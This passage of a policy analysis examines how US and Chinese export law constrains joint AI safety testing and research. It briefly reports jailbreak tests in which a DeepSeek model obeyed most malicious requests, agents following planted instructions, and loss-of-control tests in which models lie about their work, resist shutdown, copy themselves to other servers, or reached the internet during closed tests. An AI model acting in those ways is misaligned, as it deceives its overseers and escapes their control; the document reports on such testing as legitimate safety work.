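In the second exercise, nine members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, but no Chinese institute took part, and the United States was not among the nine. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The effectiveness of the safeguards and the reliability of automated grading both varied by language. A third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber risks, using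 tasks from public benchmarks. It focused on how to run such tests, not on ranking the models.

These exercises avoided most of the export problem. The first two used models that anyone could download, and none of the three required the institutes to exchange unpublished instructions for making pathogens. The exercises show that institutes in many countries can agree on a method, but they are weak evidence that the same institutes could lawfully share the results of a serious biological test.

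The United States has evaluated Chinese models without Chinese participation. In September 2025 CAISI published results from its tests of three DeepSeek models. It had downloaded the weights and run the models on its own servers, for which it needed no permission from Beijing or DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing.

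Small differences in method can't explain gaps this large. But CAISI belongs to the department that restricts chip exports to China, and DeepSeek had no part in choosing or checking the tests. The Chinese government would have good reason to want its own experts to take part in the next tests.

### One closed model, testers in London and Shanghai

Suppose an American developer invites a government institute in London and a university institute in Shanghai to test an unreleased model. The institutes will look for biological and cyber dangers and for loss of control, meaning that the model deceives its operators or resists shutdown. The Shanghai institute is not on the Entity List and has no known military ties.

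The table shows how the law would treat each transfer in December 2026. "Free" means export law requires no licence, and "barred" means the law forbids the transfer or officials would normally refuse permission.

| Transfer | US rule | Chinese rule | London | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface access | Not an export on BIS's traditional view, unless BIS sends a letter | Rules on public AI services exempt internal research | Free | Free, but some answers need a licence |
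| Weights | No control category of their own; end-use controls and letters still apply | No export control on receiving them | Free | Free on paper; wise to ask BIS first |
| Test questions | Controls on unpublished pathogen and intrusion technology | Licence for listed dual-use technology leaving China | Mostly free; State Department approval for military agents | Ordinary questions free; controlled ones need a licence; military agents barred |
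| Raw outputs | Same as for questions | Same, plus limits on sharing software flaws | Same as for questions | Same as for questions |
| Summary scores | No control if they reveal no technical detail | Free unless secret | Free | Free |
| User data | Bulk data rule | Limits on personal data leaving China | Free under export law; privacy law applies | Barred for large sensitive sets; small samples free |

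Interface access is more restricted than the first row suggests, because the model's answers also cross the border. According to Just Security's analysis, the exporter is the company that deployed the model and gave the user access, even if the user tricked the model into answering. Civil liability does not depend on fault. The American developer would therefore have to block controlled answers before they reached Shanghai, or get a licence for them. But blocking them would prevent the Shanghai testers from finding out whether the model can explain how to make a pathogen when its safeguards are removed.

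A developer could send a full copy of the weights to Shanghai without a licence, unless it knew the copy was meant for a forbidden weapons or military-intelligence use. That condition would not stop a genuine safety test, but the developer would have to be confident about what would happen to the copy afterwards. After the events of June, the developer would also have to expect a letter from BIS about any model with strong cyber abilities.

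Sending results through London does not avoid US export controls. If the British institute forwards controlled outputs to Shanghai, it re-exports them under US law, and showing them to a Chinese employee in London is a deemed re-export. Britain also has its own export controls.

Chinese law also restricts the sharing of cyber results. If the Shanghai team finds that the model can exploit an unknown flaw in a router, Chinese rules from 2021 forbid the team from sharing the unpublished flaw with anyone abroad except the router's manufacturer. The American exemption for vulnerability disclosure similarly favours sharing with people who can fix a flaw. Both countries would let the team warn the manufacturer, but neither gives it a clear right to send working exploit code to the other testers.

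The loss-of-control tests are much easier to run jointly. A transcript of a model lying about its work, or copying itself to another server, usually contains nothing on a control list. The developer and both institutes could share everything in such transcripts except any controlled technical details. But if the Shanghai institute were added to the Entity List, the developer would need a licence to send it even ordinary unpublished test software.

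The testers can obey all of these rules at once by withholding something. That could change if China's Ministry of Justice identified an American licence requirement as improper. A licence might require the Shanghai institute to promise never to pass the results to certain Chinese bodies, and the institute could then need the ministry's permission to make that promise.

### What each design gives up

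The partners could avoid most of the licences if each tested only its own models. They would agree on a method, publish it, and exchange scores. While writing the method, American and Chinese engineers could share low-level technology under the 2024 exemption for standards work. But neither side could check how hard the other had tried to break its own model's safeguards. A team that stops after ten attempts will report a safer model than a team that makes a thousand. The network's first exercise showed that small differences in method give even honest institutes different results.

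All three could also test the same American model but share only the scores. This would allow a real comparison and show whether testers in Shanghai got past safeguards that had stopped those in London, but not why. Automated graders make mistakes that are hard to detect unless someone reads the answers, and a developer cannot fix a weakness if all it has is a percentage. Sending the raw answers only to the American developer would solve part of this problem. US law does not treat information arriving from Shanghai as an export, though Chinese rules still apply to it.

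Testers can evaluate an open-weight model without anyone's consent, as the DeepSeek evaluation showed. They can also examine its internal workings, which they cannot do through an interface. But the strongest American models are closed, and a downloaded copy lacks the filters and account monitoring that a company runs around its own service. The test also usually comes too late to influence the release. Testers on both sides would still need to be careful about what they sent each other, because a pathogen protocol is not publishable just because an open model wrote it.

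Testing on the developer's premises protects the model's weights but does little to prevent deemed exports. If a Shanghai scientist reads a controlled protocol on a screen in San Francisco, US law treats this as an export to China, just as if the developer had emailed it to her. Chinese law similarly covers controlled technology that a company in Shanghai shows to a visiting American.

American staff could instead run her questions and tell her only the scores, but then she couldn't follow up a suspicious answer with a better question. She would also have to trust the developer not to train its next model on her questions, and any controlled question would need a Chinese export licence. On-site testing is most useful for studying loss of control, because the developer can keep the machines off the internet. Keeping them offline takes care. TNW mentions four incidents in which Claude models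 reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests.

For biology, testers can ask a model to engineer a harmless organism instead of a dangerous one. Anthropic already does this in some evaluations to measure how inventive models might be with dangerous organisms, according to Bloomfield and colleagues. A Chinese partner could see far more of such a test, though the answers could still be controlled if the same techniques worked on a listed pathogen. The result would be less certain, because a model that can modify a harmless bacterium might fail with a dangerous virus, or refuse to try.

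Splitting the work by risk would lose less than applying any one of these designs to the whole test. The developer and the two institutes could share the loss-of-control tests in full and use stand-ins for the joint biological tests. The American and British teams would keep the questions about real pathogens to themselves, with State Department approval where needed, and give the Shanghai team only the scores.

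## Shared safety research between US and Chinese scientists

American and Chinese scientists can lawfully do much AI safety research together if they intend to publish their findings and have not agreed to withhold them. Research on why models deceive people or ignore instructions often requires only public models and leads to an openly published paper. The legal questions become harder when a project uses a company's secrets.

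### What the research exclusion requires

The EAR define fundamental research as scientific, engineering or mathematical work whose results researchers normally publish and share widely with their colleagues. The researchers must also not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. BIS's rule, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, excludes the results from the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. Results meet this condition to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them "without restriction".

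The rule therefore depends on whether researchers are free to publish their work. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, work meant for publication counts as fundamental research even if no journal accepts it. The definition doesn't mention universities, so a company's safety team can also do fundamental research if the company lets it publish.

Some reviews before publication leave research outside the EAR. A sponsor may check that a paper does not accidentally reveal secrets the sponsor gave the researchers, and anyone may ask for a short delay to protect a patent. Suppose an American developer pays teams at Berkeley and Tsinghua to study why its chatbot flatters users. The results stay outside the EAR if the contract lets the developer strike out only its own trade secrets, but unpublished results come under the EAR if the contract also lets it block an embarrassing paper.

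A promise to delay publication has a similar effect while it lasts. Researchers who find a way past a model's safeguards often agree to withhold the details for a time, say 90 days, so that the developer can fix the weakness. The exclusion seems not to cover the unpublished details during that period, but it does once the restriction expires. Researchers who wait without having promised to are still free to publish, so they appear to keep the exclusion.

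Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's guidance, *Fundamental research exclusion exemption*, warns the lab's scientists that they also lose the exclusion if they accept restrictions based on citizenship. An American sponsor that excludes Chinese citizens to protect a project may therefore bring it under export control.

Research that loses the exclusion does not always need a licence. Most unpublished AI methods are probably EAR99, so Americans can send them to most Chinese universities without a licence. The exclusion matters most when the Chinese partner is on the Entity List or the subject itself is controlled, such as chip design or dangerous pathogens.

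### From an open paper to an unreleased model

Researchers can lawfully share open papers and their drafts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a draft counts as published if the author intends to publish it and sends it to "domestic or foreign co-authors, editors, or reviewers", to researchers doing fundamental research, or to organisers of open conferences. An American can therefore email such a draft to a co-author at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, although the academy is on the Entity List.

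Some universities are stricter than the regulation. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the exclusion does not cover collaborations with listed parties or research outside the United States. Neither limit appears in the EAR's text, so a scientist who followed them could drop a co-author the EAR allows. The université's guidance also says, correctly, that the exclusion does not cover controlled equipment.

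Private correspondence about an unpublished method depends on where the method came from. Suppose an American scientist writes to a colleague in Shanghai about a new way to detect when a model is lying. If she developed it in research she plans to publish, she needs no licence. If she learned it at a developer that keeps it secret, it is subject to the EAR. She could probably still send it to an ordinary university without a licence, but not to Zhipu, the listed developer. (Her employment contract would very likely forbid both emails.)

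Much the same applies to shared code. Posting code publicly counts as publishing it, but sharing it through a private repository is like emailing it. Some published encryption software, however, remains subject to the EAR unless it meets further conditions. Teams developing ways to protect model weights would need to check those conditions.

In a joint project on a company's unreleased model, the exclusion does not cover the model itself, because the company supplies it for the research. The exclusion covers the findings only if the company leaves the team free to publish them, and few companies would promise that in advance for a product they have not launched. A team that doesn't need to know how the newest closed models behave can avoid both problems by studying an open-weight model.

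### China's draft list of AI technologies

Chinese scientists already need to consider their country's data laws, its rules on software flaws and a technology catalogue that covers transfers through joint research. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to that catalogue, including 23 in AI, with comments open until 15 November.

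The draft excludes AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. This would give China a counterpart to the American exclusion for published work. Neither the announcement nor the ministry's explanation of it mentions an exclusion for research that scientists intend to publish but have not yet published.

The ministry plans to fill part of that gap with automatic licences. Its spokesperson said these would cover Chinese developers who release AI technology as open source, carry out joint research using foreign resources or help write international standards. Exporters should receive approval almost as soon as they apply. A Shanghai team working with Berkeley on American computers might qualify, but it would still have to apply, whereas an American team doing fundamental research does not have to.

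The draft restricts cyber research more tightly. According to the spokesperson, China would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Safety researchers study both. A Chinese scientist who built such a tool to test a model's defences might be unable to share it with an American partner until it was public. Publishing a banned technology in order to share it could itself be a breach.

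Large models would need licences too. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reported that China could restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that size. For an unreleased model, the Chinese draft would be stricter than American law, which no longer has a control category for weights. The draft is less strict on open models than the restrictions some officials had considered. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) summarised a July Reuters report that possible restrictions might cover open-weight models.

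From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect, Chinese exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or give a foreigner control of the technology's owner. The ministry can add other situations. Those named do not include ordinary co-authorship, but a Shanghai lab that licensed a listed, unpublished technique to a partner in California would have to register.

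### How much they work together

American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reported more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade, based on data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory.

Safety research follows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety papers, and stayed ahead. The comparison stops before 2023 because later data were incomplete. Most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

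Newer figures for AI as a whole are less encouraging. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from 25 years and found that US-Chinese collaboration on AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The share of papers with both US and Chinese authors has fallen in recent years. An earlier count by ETO, the Georgetown observatory, showed no such fall in AI, although Japanese government analysts found that joint US-China research in all fields fell 5 per cent in 2021, while international research in general grew 7 per cent. The difference between Zhang's and ETO's findings may partly reflect different measures, since joint papers can grow in number and still shrink as a share of a fast-growing field.

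If collaboration declines, research quality may suffer. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, supports this concern, but it doesn't prove that working together improved the research, because strong scientists may be more likely to find foreign partners.

Governments have done less joint research of their own. Their largest project is an expert review of published work. The interim international report on AI safety of May 2024 involved 30 countries, including the United States and China. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga, 2026) describes the second full report as the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. The review raises few export-control problems because the experts work mainly from papers anyone can read.

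### Which research is safest for rivals

A lawful project can still help a rival in ways a government dislikes. Bucknall and colleagues asked how far joint work in four areas might advance AI in general, help one side catch up, expose secrets or give a partner the chance to do damage.

| Area | Example | Main benefit of working together | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Both sides trust the method | Inspectors see secret hardware, or a partner builds in a way to cheat |
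| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Each side can use the other's reports | States push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster | Teams share costs and can compare results | The same machines can train stronger models |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can attack computer networks | Each side can build on the other's tests | Test methods can reveal secrets or improve a rival's model |

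They judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas for cooperation. Verification usually confirms a claim that someone has already made, so it doesn't have to improve a model or reveal anything new about it. They compared it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The partners could also develop the verification method openly and pay outsiders to look for hidden flaws. Protocols are mostly a written record of what both sides already know.

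Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. The prompt "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the technique into their products. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could still cooperate on evaluations of less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased answers.

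This is the reasoned judgement of a group of specialists, who did not measure what past projects leaked and left the benefits of each area for later research. It matches export law only partly. Protocols raise few concerns in the specialists' view or under export law, particularly since the 2024 exemption for standards work. But some ways of verifying computing power depend on features inside the chip, and American engineers would need a licence to share controlled chip technology with a Chinese team. They could far more freely share a method for studying how an open language model works internally, although such methods are among those that worry critics most.

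### The argument that safety research helps a rival

RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* warned that many safety techniques also make AI more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can teach a model to avoid harm or to follow the Communist Party's ideology. Developers could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a network, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese companies short of chips.

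Even a technique that only makes AI safer could create risks. RAND compares such techniques to seat belts and brakes that let a driver go faster. If China's armed forces trusted their AI more, they might use it where a remaining fault could start a crisis.

RAND's main historical comparison is with permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the 1960s. American officials later refused to share the locks with Pakistan, partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it had better control over them.

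Bucknall and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the Soviet case. The early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without giving away weapon designs, and both sides gained from preventing an accident. By that standard, a scientist should ask whether she can explain a safety technique without explaining how to build a better model. She often can if the technique is a way to report incidents, but not if it is a new training method.

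The Pakistani case fits military AI better than chatbots. A general may well keep an unreliable system out of a command post until someone makes it safer, but commercial developers have been less patient. DeepSeek released a model that obeyed most overtly malicious requests when American testers used a common jailbreak. Withholding safety techniques has not kept products like that from being released, and people outside China can download the model too.

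RAND considers the objection that capable Chinese researchers will find most of these techniques anyway, and answers that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That answer has become more important as AI takes over more of the research, but it applies mainly to techniques that Americans keep secret. An interpretability paper published in California is available in Shanghai the same day, whether or not it has a Chinese co-author, so a ban on co-authorship would protect little.

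The two sides of this argument disagree less than they appear to, and two of Bucknall's co-authors worked at RAND. The RAND commentary doesn't oppose contact. It notes that earlier contact between experts helped make the Soviet exchange possible, and it recommends starting with risk management and incident reporting. Americans might learn from China's AI regulations, which already require companies to report some incidents.

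### Funders, visas and employers

American policy has long favoured open research. Under NSDD-189, a presidential directive quoted in UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, the government should classify federally funded fundamental research if national security requires control over it. Otherwise, officials may not restrict the research unless a statute provides for it. Congress can therefore still pass restrictions, and agencies can attach conditions to grants that universities are free to refuse but may not be able to afford to lose.

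The Defense Department keeps a list of foreign institutions of concern, under section 1286 of a 2018 defence act. In August 2026 the department told 30 American universities to audit their work with institutions on the list, according to the Shenzhen government's trade bulletin. An audit does not make a joint paper illegal, but a professor with a defence grant may avoid working with a co-author in China because it could put her laboratory's funding at risk.

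Visas probably affect more research than the co-authorship figures suggest. Those figures go by where authors work, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. Studies cited by the Carnegie Endowment found that researchers originally from China contribute at least as much to America's leading AI papers as those from the United States. The Wire China spoke to a computer scientist at a top American public university who now finds it very hard to attract any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. Others it interviewed blamed visa restrictions and the legacy of the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage. (Chinese scientists also face their own government's new power to stop some of them from leaving.)

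Caution also discourages collaboration. "The chilling effect is real," Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China, adding that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. These are individual impressions, but they are consistent with Zhang's figures.

### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 one of the main AI conferences briefly shut out many Chinese researchers by mistake. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), run by a foundation in California, published a handbook on 23 March saying it would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covers many lists. The companies affected included Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The previous year, Chinese researchers had presented more papers at NeurIPS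 than American researchers had.

Caixin Global's *Top AI conference tightens sanctions compliance, snaring Chinese tech giants* (2026) reported that the China Computer Federation urged its members to stay away from the conference unless the rule changed, and that some senior researchers resigned from their conference posts. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest science and technology association, announced a boycott that Friday.

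NeurIPS withdrew the policy four days after publishing it. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, explaining that the tool covered a "significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference was legally required to follow, and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. According to The Wire China, the organisers had meant to apply only a list aimed at terrorists and drug traffickers. On this subject, the revised NeurIPS handbook now only links to State Department guidelines.

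Export law had never required the wider ban. The EAR does not cover a paper sent to conference organisers for publication, even if its author works for Huawei. The Commerce Department had told the engineering society IEEE much the same about peer review in 2019. NeurIPS corrected its error faster than IEEE had, but the consequences lasted longer. The Chinese association kept its decision not to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists' work. One former organiser told The Wire China that many of his Chinese colleagues would not submit papers because they feared that doing so would look "politically incorrect" at home and harm their careers.

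## A third-country lab that works with both sides

Suppose a lab in Singapore tests an American company's unreleased model under contract. It also runs a project with a Chinese company on why AI agents hide their mistakes from users. The lab's Singaporean founders own all of it. The lab rents 40 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips, from a local data centre, and the Chinese company's engineers can log in to 20 of them. The Chinese company is not on any US list, and the two projects share no files.

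In December 2026, neither the lab nor the data centre would need an American licence for this use of the servers, and no Chinese order forbids them to follow American rules. The engineers use 160 chips, whose combined performance is about a fifth of the 12,000,000 TPP above which the November 2026 rule applies. The American contract is more likely to cause trouble. Singapore is not a member of the Australia Group, so the lab may need a licence to see pathogen instructions that the developer could show a tester in London without one. The contract will probably also restrict what the lab tells anyone in China.

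### Changing one fact at a time

If the joint project grows to 95 servers, all open to the Chinese engineers, it uses 760 chips, which is over the limit, and the data centre needs an American licence. The lab can't avoid this by running the experiments itself and sending back the results, because the Bureau of Industry and Security covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. A study that the two partners design and publish together is harder to classify, because the lab is also doing it for itself.

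If BIS counts all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, other customers can put the operator over the limit even if the lab's project doesn't grow. A Shanghai game studio renting 640 H200s in the same building, or at a linked site in Johor, Malaysia, would do this by bringing the total to 800. The lab could then lose half its servers because of a customer it didn't know about.

A Chinese investor with 20 per cent of the shares would change little, since the rule depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The data centre's operator would still want to know about the investor, because BIS expects it to check its customers for Chinese ownership or control. If the investor bought the whole lab, the lab's use of all 320 chips would count as Chinese use. The lab would also need a licence to buy its own advanced chips, and BIS would normally refuse to grant one.

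Suppose BIS puts the Chinese partner on the Entity List halfway through the project. The lab may keep talking to the partner and publish with it. It can probably also send test software that its own staff wrote in Singapore, provided the software contains little or no controlled American code. But it would need a licence to pass on even ordinary unpublished software from an American supplier. If the lab had built its tests on such a supplier's toolkit, it would have to check them part by part to find out what it could still share.

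American citizens on the staff may study deceptive agents with Chinese colleagues unless they know the work will support a weapons programme or certain military-intelligence users. A Chinese citizen on the staff is more of a problem for the American contract, because showing her a controlled answer from the model can count as a re-export to China.

The lab would be far more exposed to Chinese law if it opened an office in Shanghai. Staff there would need a Chinese licence to send listed technology back to Singapore. Officials could inspect the office, and a Chinese blocking order would bind the subsidiary that runs it.

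### The point of true conflict

None of these changes alone creates a true conflict, because the lab can obey both countries by stopping or shrinking the joint project. The two laws conflict only when the project is over the American limit, BIS has refused a licence, and a Chinese ministry has formally forbidden compliance with the American rule. The data centre then breaks American law if it lets the Chinese engineers keep their access, and disobeys the Chinese ban if it cuts them off because of the American rule.

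A ban on complying with the rule might also block the usual solutions, which are for the operator to apply for a licence or for the lab to cut the project to 94 servers, just under the limit. Both steps might count as complying with the rule, and so might even asking the operator's Chinese customers who owns them.

An American court might still find no true conflict, because the test in *Hartford Fire* is whether the lab could have obeyed both states. A Chinese ban on stopping for one particular reason does not oblige the lab to continue, so a lab that stopped because the study had finished would break neither law. The defence of foreign compulsion would probably also fail if the court applied the conditions in the antitrust guidelines. They require that the compelled conduct could take place entirely within the territory of the state that ordered it, and these servers are in Singapore.

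The effect would also depend on which Chinese ministry acted. An order under the Commerce Ministry's 2021 blocking rules, which probably come first, would bind a Shanghai subsidiary but probably not the lab in Singapore. The Ministry of Justice could claim to bind both through a finding under Decree 835. Its Announcement No. 8, on the EU's investigation of JD.com, forbids any organisation or individual to carry out the measure or assist with it. The announcement is only a few lines long and gives no time to adjust.

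### Why the lab's reason for leaving matters

If the lab dropped its Chinese partner today and cited the November rule, it would not be implementing an identified measure under Decree 835, because China has not publicly identified any American chip control as one. The partner could still sue under the older Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, as a Hong Kong company did when a Singaporean shipping line refused to deliver its goods.

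After an identification, a letter telling the partner that American export rules require the lab to end the partner's access would be strong evidence of a breach. A data centre that blocked the engineers' accounts would be carrying out the measure, and a lab that supplied the list of accounts might be assisting. The partner could then sue for its losses in a Chinese court. According to China Daily, the authorities will guide and support such lawsuits. If the lawyers who call the decree restrained are right, the authorities could impose fines and other administrative penalties only after issuing a prohibition order.

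A lab that ends the project because the partner has not paid for six months, or because the study is complete, isn't implementing the American rule. Mixed motives are harder to judge. Suppose the data centre declines to renew the engineers' access because it earns little from them and their presence might make a licence necessary. The reason is commercial, but it would not exist without the American rule. In the Bank Melli case, the EU's highest court made the company prove another motive once the circumstances looked suspicious. No known case shows whether Chinese judges would do the same under Decree 835.

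The lab can reduce this risk when it signs the contract. An end date and a fixed limit of, say, 160 chips would let it stop on schedule, or refuse to expand, without mentioning American law. The contract could also let the lab leave whenever American law requires it to. That clause would protect the lab against a claim for breach of contract, but it might later help the partner prove why the lab left.

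### What China could reach in Singapore

Even without an office in China, a lab could lose money its Chinese partner owes it, its staff's access to conferences in Beijing, or the use of Chinese data. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) points out that Decree 835 adds to China's existing authority to retaliate against foreign companies that implement foreign sanctions and similar measures.

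The lab could also face enforcement of a Chinese damages award at home, because Singapore's courts can enforce Chinese money judgments in commercial cases. The two countries' supreme courts signed a memorandum on the subject in 2018. A Singaporean judge might refuse enforcement on public policy grounds if the award punished the lab for obeying another country's export law, but the lab would have to argue this in court.

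China has already acted against a technical analysis company in a third country. In October 2025 it put TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them and had reported on Huawei's chips, on its unreliable entity list. The listing barred Chinese organisations from cooperating with the company or sending it data. Among other things, the ministry accused the companies it listed that day of helping foreign governments suppress Chinese firms. A lab whose main business is testing Chinese models could not easily survive such a ban.

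The United States can usually do the lab more damage than China can. BIS has threatened foreigners involved in evading the November rule with a place on the Entity List or a temporary ban on receiving American exports. Either would probably end the lab's American contract. Most labs in this position would therefore follow the American rule, as most European companies did with American sanctions on Iran. A data centre in Johor that earns most of its income from Chinese tenants might decide differently.

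### Singapore and its neighbours

Singapore has tried to satisfy Washington without publicly taking its side against China. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports a joint statement on the November rule from Singapore's digital and trade ministries. The government said it was studying the rule's details and working with affected companies. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) quotes the government, which said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to "circumvent or violate the laws of other countries".

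Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). She also said that Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed, a computing company suspected of diverting chips to China (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). Two days after BIS announced the rule, the two governments agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access to advanced American technology (CNA, 2026, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). The agreement did not exempt Singapore from the rule.

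Singapore does not treat other countries' unilateral export controls as its own law, but it can punish dishonesty connected with them. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. A lab that told its data centre the truth about its Chinese partner could therefore breach the American rule without necessarily committing an offence in Singapore.

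Singapore's AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University, is in a stronger position than a private lab because it belongs to the international network of testing institutes and does not depend on one commercial contract. But the Chinese government is not in that network, and the institute needs American chips and developers willing to open their models, just as a private lab does.

Malaysia has gone further in its own law. Since July 2025 anyone who exports or trans-ships advanced American AI chips through the country has needed a Malaysian permit. In November 2026 its trade ministry was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again and, if so, whether they had left lawfully, Ang reports. Thailand's vice commerce minister promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule, and earlier in the year its officials raided Megaspeed's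 local subsidiary, where they found server racks without the processors. (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.)

Data-centre operators have said little about what they will do with their Chinese customers. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was still interim. An American-owned operator can bring new chips into Singapore or Malaysia without the country licence if it meets the reporting requirements, so a Singapore lab may find it easier to rent from one. The US government can also punish an American operator more easily than a foreign one.

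### The choice made in Abu Dhabi

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is the clearest case of a third-country developer cutting its Chinese ties. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies. At the end of 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42, and in February reports emerged that its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings.

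That April, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, with security assurances that the American and Emirati governments had helped negotiate. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned developer. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

G42 made its choice before any blocking order existed, and it wanted far more computing power than a testing lab does. The November rule would not have required it to sell shares in Chinese companies. But it needed the American government's continuing approval, which gave Washington influence over parts of its business that no rule covered. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored licence requirements for a group of countries including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so Gulf states still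 need that approval.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain is close to the United States on AI security. In November 2026 it joined Japan, the United States and others in a plan to strengthen AI supply chain security (*Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*, 2026). Its AI Security Institute depends on American developers for early access to their models, so it could lose much of its work in a conflict with Washington over a Chinese partner.

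Unlike Singapore, Britain has a law, the 1980 act it used in the pipeline dispute, under which a minister could direct a London lab not to comply with an American control. No minister has shown any sign of doing so over AI. A direction would leave the lab in the position John Brown was in in 1982, with its own government's backing but no American supplies.

European governments have objected more openly, though over chipmaking machines and not AI research. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The act is a bill in Congress that could further restrict sales to China by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. The Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing that the Netherlands must decide on its own export controls, and the EU's trade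 commissioner also voiced serious concerns. (The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has every reason to publicise a quarrel between allies.)

The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market to evaluate it, whereas a private lab in Singapore can only request access. If BIS sent another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, a developer might have to refuse Europe access that EU law requires, creating a true conflict between the laws of allies. China might also object to European demands for records kept in China, as it did in the JD.com case.

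### What protection a third country can offer

If Singapore restricted large rentals of computing power to Chinese companies under its own export law, the lab could tell its partner that it was obeying the law of the place where it works. Territory is the least disputed ground for jurisdiction, so China would have a weaker case for calling the measure improper. Washington might also drop its own requirement, as it did for chipmaking machines from countries with equivalent controls. But Singapore would be adopting American policy and could expect Beijing to retaliate. The partner would lose the computing power under either country's rules.

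The EU blocking statute would not help a lab in Paris unless the EU added the November rule to the statute's annex. The lab would then break European law by following the American rule, and American companies could still refuse to supply the lab.

Assurances between governments can secure chips for a whole country, but they usually require audits and checks on customers, and an American president can withdraw them. They may also require companies to cut ties with China, as G42 did. An agreement like the one Singapore is seeking would protect the joint project only if it expressly allowed some work with Chinese partners.

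The lab can protect itself further by separating its computing resources. It could rent 20 servers in a building with no other Chinese customers and keep them off the network it uses for the American model. The lab would then pay for idle machines when one project is quiet, and it would find it harder to compare results from the two sets of servers. Separate servers also don't prevent someone who works on both projects from revealing a controlled method to the Chinese partner in conversation.

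The lab could go further by splitting into two companies, one holding the American contract and the other the Chinese project, each with its own staff, bank account and directors. If BIS listed the company with the Chinese project, the listing would not automatically extend to the other. The founders would have to pay for two sets of managers and lawyers, a heavy burden for a lab with 30 employees.

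Common ownership would still connect the two companies. The November rule covers indirect supply, and the American affiliates rule could return in January. Chinese countermeasures can extend to organisations that a listed person controls or helps run. Two companies with different owners would be safer, but then no single lab would work with both sides.

### How neutral can such a lab be?

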